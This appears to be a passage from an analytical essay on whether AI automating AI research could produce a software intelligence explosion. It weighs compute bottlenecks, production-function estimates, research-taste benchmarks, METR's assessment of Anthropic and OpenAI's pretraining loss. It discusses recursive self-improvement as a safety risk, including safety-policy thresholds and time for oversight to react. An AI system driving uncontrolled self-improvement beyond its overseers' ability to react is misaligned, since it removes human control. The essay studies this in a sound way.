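One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity would add up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement, and that AI systems doing research would face it just as people do.

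However, the r model already includes this decline. At r = 2, each doubling of software takes 41 per cent more research than the one before, but progress accelerates because the workforce has doubled. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research productivity fell 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. That corresponds to an r of about 5, in line with Eth and Davidson's reported estimates of 5 to 7 for hardware. Falling research productivity means that r is finite, but r can still be above 1.

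Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Bottlenecks also lead Cunningham and colleagues to expect growth spurts, and they are a good reason to doubt that an acceleration would last. Thorstad's examples of physical constraints, such as mines, factories and the size of transistors, mostly concern hardware, so they matter less to a software loop that uses existing chips.

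Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, citing chess and Go ratings among his examples. But these ratings are logarithmic, since every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale, and Thorstad reasonably asks his opponents to choose one and justify it. Davidson and Houlden measure software by its usefulness for research, counting it as doubled when it helps as much as doubling the number of copies would. This scale fits the question, but they have to guess how many copies a gain in capability is worth, and their estimate of r depends on that guess.

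Thorstad's most persuasive point is that growth at one time is weak evidence of growth much later. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, citing Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than most people and helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of a field, before anyone has used up the easy ideas, can't show that this pattern will continue through many rounds of improvement. Estimates of r use much better data but have a similar weakness. A value of 1.4 for image recognition over about a decade doesn't show that r will stay above 1 while AI becomes a million times more efficient.

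In reply to such criticisms, *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model.

Thorstad's arguments work best against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. Packing three years of progress into one would require much less growth than that, but it is still a demanding forecast. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so software alone would have to supply a thousandfold gain in that year on fixed chips. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, six years of better data and training recipes produced a 44-fold gain.

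## Whether limited computing power would stop the software loop

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new AI method will work without training models with it, which takes chips. The basic model of the software loop leaves out this constraint and assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But a company with a fixed stock of chips might add millions of AI researchers and gain little, because most of them would be waiting for experiments to finish. Once they had made the experiments as efficient as possible, progress would slow down, since finding new ideas takes more and more experiments.

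A fixed supply of chips could also hold back the loop by keeping training runs too small to exploit some inventions. And each new model takes time to train, no matter how many researchers are available. Most of the debate has been about compute for experiments.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe how two inputs work together with a "constant elasticity of substitution" production function. With equal weights on the inputs, it is

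Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. K and L are both set to 1 at today's levels, which makes Y equal to 1 as well. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive and complements when ρ is negative, which puts σ below 1 and means that more of one input adds little without more of the other.

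Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and only the compute term remains:

Y → (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

Unlimited labour only doubles the pace of progress at ρ = −1, but multiplies it by 32 (2⁵) at ρ = −0.2. If ρ is zero or above, more labour can raise the pace without limit.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 2× |
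| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | none |

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the objection in these terms in a post for Epoch AI. They said they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where economists had put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that with this value, a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the formula, a σ of 0.7 caps the pace of progress at five to six times today's.

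Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100, but he doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Many are based on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, rather than making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human firms take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganize their research in days or weeks.

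### What AI companies have spent their money on

Ryan Greenblatt compared the formula with AI's history. Since AlexNet in 2012, experiment compute has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and the human labour going into frontier research by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, either labour should be a severe bottleneck by now or compute must have been one in 2012. If ρ is −0.4, both inputs matter equally today and labour has grown 3,000-fold, then doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 1 per cent, which is hard to believe.

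This is a strong argument against a low ρ when K stands for raw compute. It is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with companies' total compute, so the number of such experiments a company can run has changed much less than its total compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ both ways. They put together annual data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, then

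ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The easier it is to replace people with compute, the more compute per employee a company will use as chips get cheaper relative to wages.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the four companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58. At that value, the two are good substitutes, and limited compute would not cap software progress.

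Their other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive. If compute gets ten times cheaper but a frontier run needs a thousand times as much of it, the price of an experiment rises a hundredfold. The companies paid the higher prices instead of replacing experiments with people, as they would if people were a poor substitute. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

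Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, software can grow explosively only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They don't know which version is right, and the choice between them matters far more than the statistical error in either.

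The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs 10 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. This problem is worst for the frontier version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

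Whitfill and Wu say their results were similar in every check they tried. But in one check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate across the threshold, from 2.58 to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments are enough

If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Better software therefore increases the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. Since neither input is fixed, the ceiling on progress disappears even if the two are strong complements.

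More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips only if experiments at a fixed level of capability stay useful. The company will also train more capable frontier models, and if its researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of those models, the same chips can run only as many experiments as before. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that it was still unclear whether experiments need more compute as frontier training runs grow.

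Davidson expects researchers to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a company's compute. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, but software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence about the whole field, but weaker evidence about a single company. OpenAI's compute recently grew about fourfold a year. If its training runs had grown fivefold a year, in line with the trend for the largest language models, the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run would have fallen by only a fifth each year. Small experiments may also undervalue inventions that help more at larger scales.

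Davidson's other main argument is that the ceilings implied by economists' estimates are implausibly low. He imagines adding trillions of superintelligent researchers to a company with today's chips. They could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the software. He finds it implausible that this would make progress less than ten times faster, and somewhat implausible that it would make it less than 30 times faster. He also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

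These are guesses about something nobody has seen, and Davidson uses them to estimate that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. The exact value in that range makes little difference early in a software explosion but a large one later. With ten times as much labour, progress is 2.8 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times faster at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times as much labour, it is 20 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times faster at ρ = 0. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Growth of that size would take about five years at recent rates.

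Fixed compute could stop an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute and a third on people. If ρ is zero and those shares reflect what each input contributes, the production function becomes

Y = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3).

A thousand times as much labour then makes research only ten times faster, and the returns to software research, r, fall to a third of their measured value. Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden lowered r only from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute that stops growing. With a threefold reduction, their final estimate would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. But the threefold reduction also assumes a fixed supply of experiments, so it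 largely disappears if small experiments are enough.

### Replacing experiments with better judgement

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this ability, which they call experimental taste. They wrote eight new research tasks, including choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and kept the details secret so the answers would not end up in training data.

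In each task, the AI being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8 in every case, writes the programs and runs them one at a time on a single H100 chip. This separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match the best expert's 40-hour result has a compute multiplier of 2.

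Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123.

This is good evidence that judgement can replace some compute. In the production function, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as 2.3 times as much experiment compute (K). The ceiling is proportional to K, so at ρ = −0.2 it would rise from 32 to about 74. If judgement keeps improving, the ceiling keeps rising without new chips.

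Models are improving rapidly only in how soon they reach a given result. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results and ignored the compute used, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. They also found no truly new component in the 540 submitted solutions they examined, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either, but a software loop that has used up the easy improvements may depend on new inventions to continue.

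Each task also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by half or a little more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark from August 2026 tests something closer to that, the ability to judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's expert judgements 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for human researchers.

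More thinking may also reduce the number of experiments an AI needs to run. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval includes no improvement. An AI that could reliably predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results so far. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

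Jaffe and Sherburn then added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which AI had helped research only by doing more of the thinking. If AI directs all the research and the trend holds at frontier scale, the loop becomes self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. The loop does not become self-sustaining if people still receive a third of research spending and experiments take more than about 30 per cent, which is probably close to how AI companies divide their budgets now, judging by Ho and Whitfill's estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, and the trend is too weak to support more than that because it was measured on single chips over less than a year.

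### Inventions that need larger training runs

Researchers with good judgement can find an improvement with fewer experiments, but they can't make an invention that only helps at large scale work in a small training run. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which researchers know exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence but don't have enough compute to use them. A company with a fixed supply of chips could end up in a milder version of this position. Its AI researchers might discover excellent methods for training runs a thousand times larger than any it can carry out.

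The company could make its largest training run bigger once, by moving chips from other uses. If final training runs take 10 per cent of its research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, they could grow at most tenfold. That would leave nothing for experiments, and the company also needs chips to run its AI researchers, so a smaller shift is more realistic.

Davidson accepts that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, which they could no longer do with a fixed supply of chips. To estimate the effect, he compares Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image recognition, measured at a fixed level of accuracy, with Epoch AI's nine months. Multiplying r by 9/16 lowers it from 3 to about 1.7, the reduction that he and Houlden made in their estimate. One pair of measurements from image recognition is weak evidence for such a large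 adjustment. The gap between progress at a fixed scale and at growing scales could be larger or smaller for language models.

### Waiting for training and experiments

Even a company with plenty of compute has to wait for a training run to finish. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that having to train each new generation of AI from scratch would slow the loop but would not stop it from accelerating, since later runs could be shorter.

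Retraining could still delay a software explosion considerably. In a spreadsheet model from the same note, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, it lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second, whereas without retraining it could be over in about three and a half months. The extra months would give governments or the company itself meaningful time to react. Developers could still make some improvements to an existing model, such as further post-training, without waiting for a new training run.

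Experiments also take time, and some can start only when others have finished. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models have left this out. In those models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. More chips let a company run more series of experiments at once, but they don't shorten any one series.

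A million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records instantly and new copies need no training. This could allow a large jump in how many can work usefully at once, but there would still be a limit. If better tools raise that limit at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises too slowly, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

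Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments ran one after another, so a multiplier of 2.3 means the AI reached the expert's result in less than half the chip time. Better judgement therefore shortens a series of experiments, which extra chips can't do.

### Tests of the objection

Davidson's estimate of ρ rests largely on intuition, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates on 27 observations. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued in a newsletter for Epoch AI that researchers had got most of what they could from theory and patchy historical data, and should run experiments instead. They proposed:

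- training models with different combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much progress comes from data;
- giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, to see how much the budget affects what they discover;
- testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Patel and Han have since done the first of these with small models. Gundlach and colleagues' work on transformers and LSTMs is a limited version of the third. A full version would require a frontier-scale training run, which very few organizations can afford.

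Randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers would test the compute bottleneck most directly, but apparently nobody has published such a study with human researchers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work up to September 2026, doesn't include one. That month, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a study among the data they would like AI companies to produce. They acknowledge that it would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

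Studies of how AI agents use compute have had mixed results. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents could each spend up to 1,000 chip-hours on training a model. Those that used more did not produce better models. One agent used only 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. But *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs by the same agent on the same model and found that runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55. Neither result shows what extra compute would have achieved, because the agents chose how much to use and may have kept going when their search was going well.

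*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) came closer to a proper test by having the same agent redo eight research projects on much more powerful chips. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent was apparently too poor at designing experiments to benefit from more compute. Better agents might well be limited by compute.

The tools for a better test now exist. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for AI research agents, an experimenter can change an agent's total budget alone. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to speed up NanoGPT training, to see when additional agents stop helping. Varying the number of agents and the amount of compute separately would give an estimate of σ that doesn't depend on wages, chip prices or guesses about company budgets, but it would apply only to small models. An AI company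 would have to assign compute at random to its own teams to find out whether frontier research is different.

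## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Finding out whether the software loop has begun takes data from inside AI companies, not just models of the loop. Some of that data became public in November 2026. METR published an assessment of Anthropic after spending eleven weeks there, and OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. By these measures, both companies' models have lately been improving much faster than before. It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused, because other things changed at the same time.

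### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

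METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

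The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. There are too few models to tell whether the pace doubled or there was a jump plus a smaller acceleration.

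METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but considers this very uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

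Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence. The public can partly assess the figure of 1.9, but has to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

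Small differences in these estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was large but had not reached that level. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

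### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what a doubled pace implies about Anthropic's researchers. Cotra starts with the two factors in effective compute, software and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double its pace for effective compute to grow twice as fast.

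Let a be the normal yearly growth rate of software efficiency and c the growth rate of training compute, both on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute then grows at a + c. To double this while c stays the same, software has to grow at 2(a + c) − c, or 2a + c. Dividing by a gives

software speed-up = 2 + c/a.

Software has to improve 3 times as fast as before if software and compute normally contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if software normally grows twice as fast as compute. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. If software normally improves only 2.5-fold a year while compute grows fourfold, software has to improve 3.5 times as fast.

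Cotra then converts the software speed-up into an increase in research labour, assuming that labour and experiment compute are equally important and that the pace of software progress therefore rises with the square root of each. With experiment compute growing as before, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

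For an overall speed-up of m, the first formula becomes m + (m − 1)c/a. The table shows the results for the range METR considered plausible, with c/a between 0.5 and 1 and AI responsible for the whole acceleration.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.45–1.6× | 2.1–2.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.6–1.8× | 2.6–3.2× |
| 2× | 2.5–3× | 6.3–9× |
| 3× | 4–5× | 16–25× |

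An error in METR's estimate therefore grows at each step. If the true figure is 1.4, AI needs to make researchers only about three times as productive. The result also depends on the weight given to labour. If that weight is only a third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of how AI companies divide their budgets, doubling the pace requires 16 to 27 times as much labour.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason, but says it could be much higher or lower.

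How large this correction should be depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose that research effort normally triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed. In the basic model of the software loop, keeping software progress at s times its normal pace for t years takes

s × 3^((s − 1)t)

times the normal effort, whatever the value of r. If only labour can make up the difference, it has to increase by the square of this number. Doubling the pace of software progress takes 12 times as much labour after six months, close to Cotra's figure. But a pace of 2.5 times normal takes 32 times as much after six months and about 170 times as much after a year. Those numbers are hard to believe. If Anthropic's software really has been improving 2.5 times as fast since October 2025, extra labour was probably not the only cause.

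More compute for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also uses chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. Allowing for the extra experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

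Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent leaves 44 per cent for AI. The labour needed also falls sharply. Software could improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast with 2.5 to 3 times as much of each input, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

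If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI would still be a cause of the whole gain. But a company can't keep multiplying its chips as easily as it can improve its software, so an acceleration that needs both is less likely to continue than one that needs only better software.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Cotra's estimate of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which Cotra considers much more valuable than having ten people do the work, because a team has to coordinate. Anthropic's staff give a similar figure in informal reports, putting the benefit from the company's internal models at about 12 times.

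The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used came from a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

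METR had already criticized an earlier survey of this kind in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing may have affected the answers. METR's research has also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Another problem is that staff count some work that nobody would have done without AI. For example, in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on them.

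Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents more than double what individual researchers get done. If people spent half their time coding, and each piece of code still required the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produced. The larger increase suggests that extra code can replace some of the other work. Others at METR disagree. People may also write more code simply because it takes less effort. One person who replied to Kwa reported testing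 more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Tests of particular research skills show faster improvement than the staff surveys do. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

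Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked Claude to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company can therefore have AI that is superhuman at some research tasks and still progress only somewhat faster.

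Even a large speed-up would not show that the loop can sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does.

The staff's estimates tripled from 4 in March to 12 by early November. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, so it would have risen by roughly 19 points in those eight months, which implies about 6 per cent more productivity per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop needs a gain of 15 per cent per point if software normally improves threefold a year, and 7 per cent if it improves tenfold. This is a rough check, because the staff's estimates come from different groups of people and may not be comparable, but it doesn't suggest that the loop has passed either threshold.

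### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data cover a different stage of development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them on 22 November and argued for using loss to compare developers and set safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he considers progress in predicting text the key to understanding advances in AI, because other training methods mostly harness intelligence gained in this first stage of training.

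The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

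In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had measured for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because, under a scaling law, the curve should flatten over time if compute grows at a steady rate.

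The factor of seven is due in large part to the slow period before it. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. It then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but almost entirely through post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The first line therefore averages a quick fall in loss with a long period of little change.

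The measurement also has problems. GPT-4o, from 2024, uses a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If it produces fewer and longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which could have hidden some real progress. That would make the early trend look too flat but would not explain a fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. AI now writes much of the code at AI companies, so newer models may also predict such code better because they were trained on more code like it.

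Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and Kaplan reports that its loss has also fallen over time. The two companies' losses are not directly comparable because their tokenizers, test data and training methods differ. A change of slope within one company's series is more informative than a comparison between the two.

The sharp break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in another capability index, the MCI. On 5 December, METR proposed an explanation in a note that it describes as less thoroughly checked than its usual research. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token without first thinking at length. Most benchmarks let a finished model write a long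 chain of thought, and training it to use that well can raise its score without lowering its loss. A model with a much better base could therefore score only slightly higher than an older one that uses long answers very well.

If METR is right, the indices may be missing progress that will show up once developers train the new models to think longer. But better prediction of OpenAI's code may be less useful than the loss curve suggests.

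### Explanations that don't rely on AI researchers

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the fall in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, long enough for a large training run, which usually takes three or four. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the two years of research and then scaled up several times using chips it had accumulated.

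On this account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and people did most of the research. This explanation fits the evidence that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and that GPT-6 probably took more. It also resembles the hardware overhang on a small scale, since a delay in one input let the other build up. gw doesn't claim to be certain, and the argument relies on guesses about which model is which. But anyone who attributes the break to AI should first rule out catching up as the explanation.

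According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's models were responsible for this change and that Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company had one roughly twofold speed-up, with steady progress before and after it. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which could explain the later speed-up. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were still poor in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why they should get the credit for Anthropic's.

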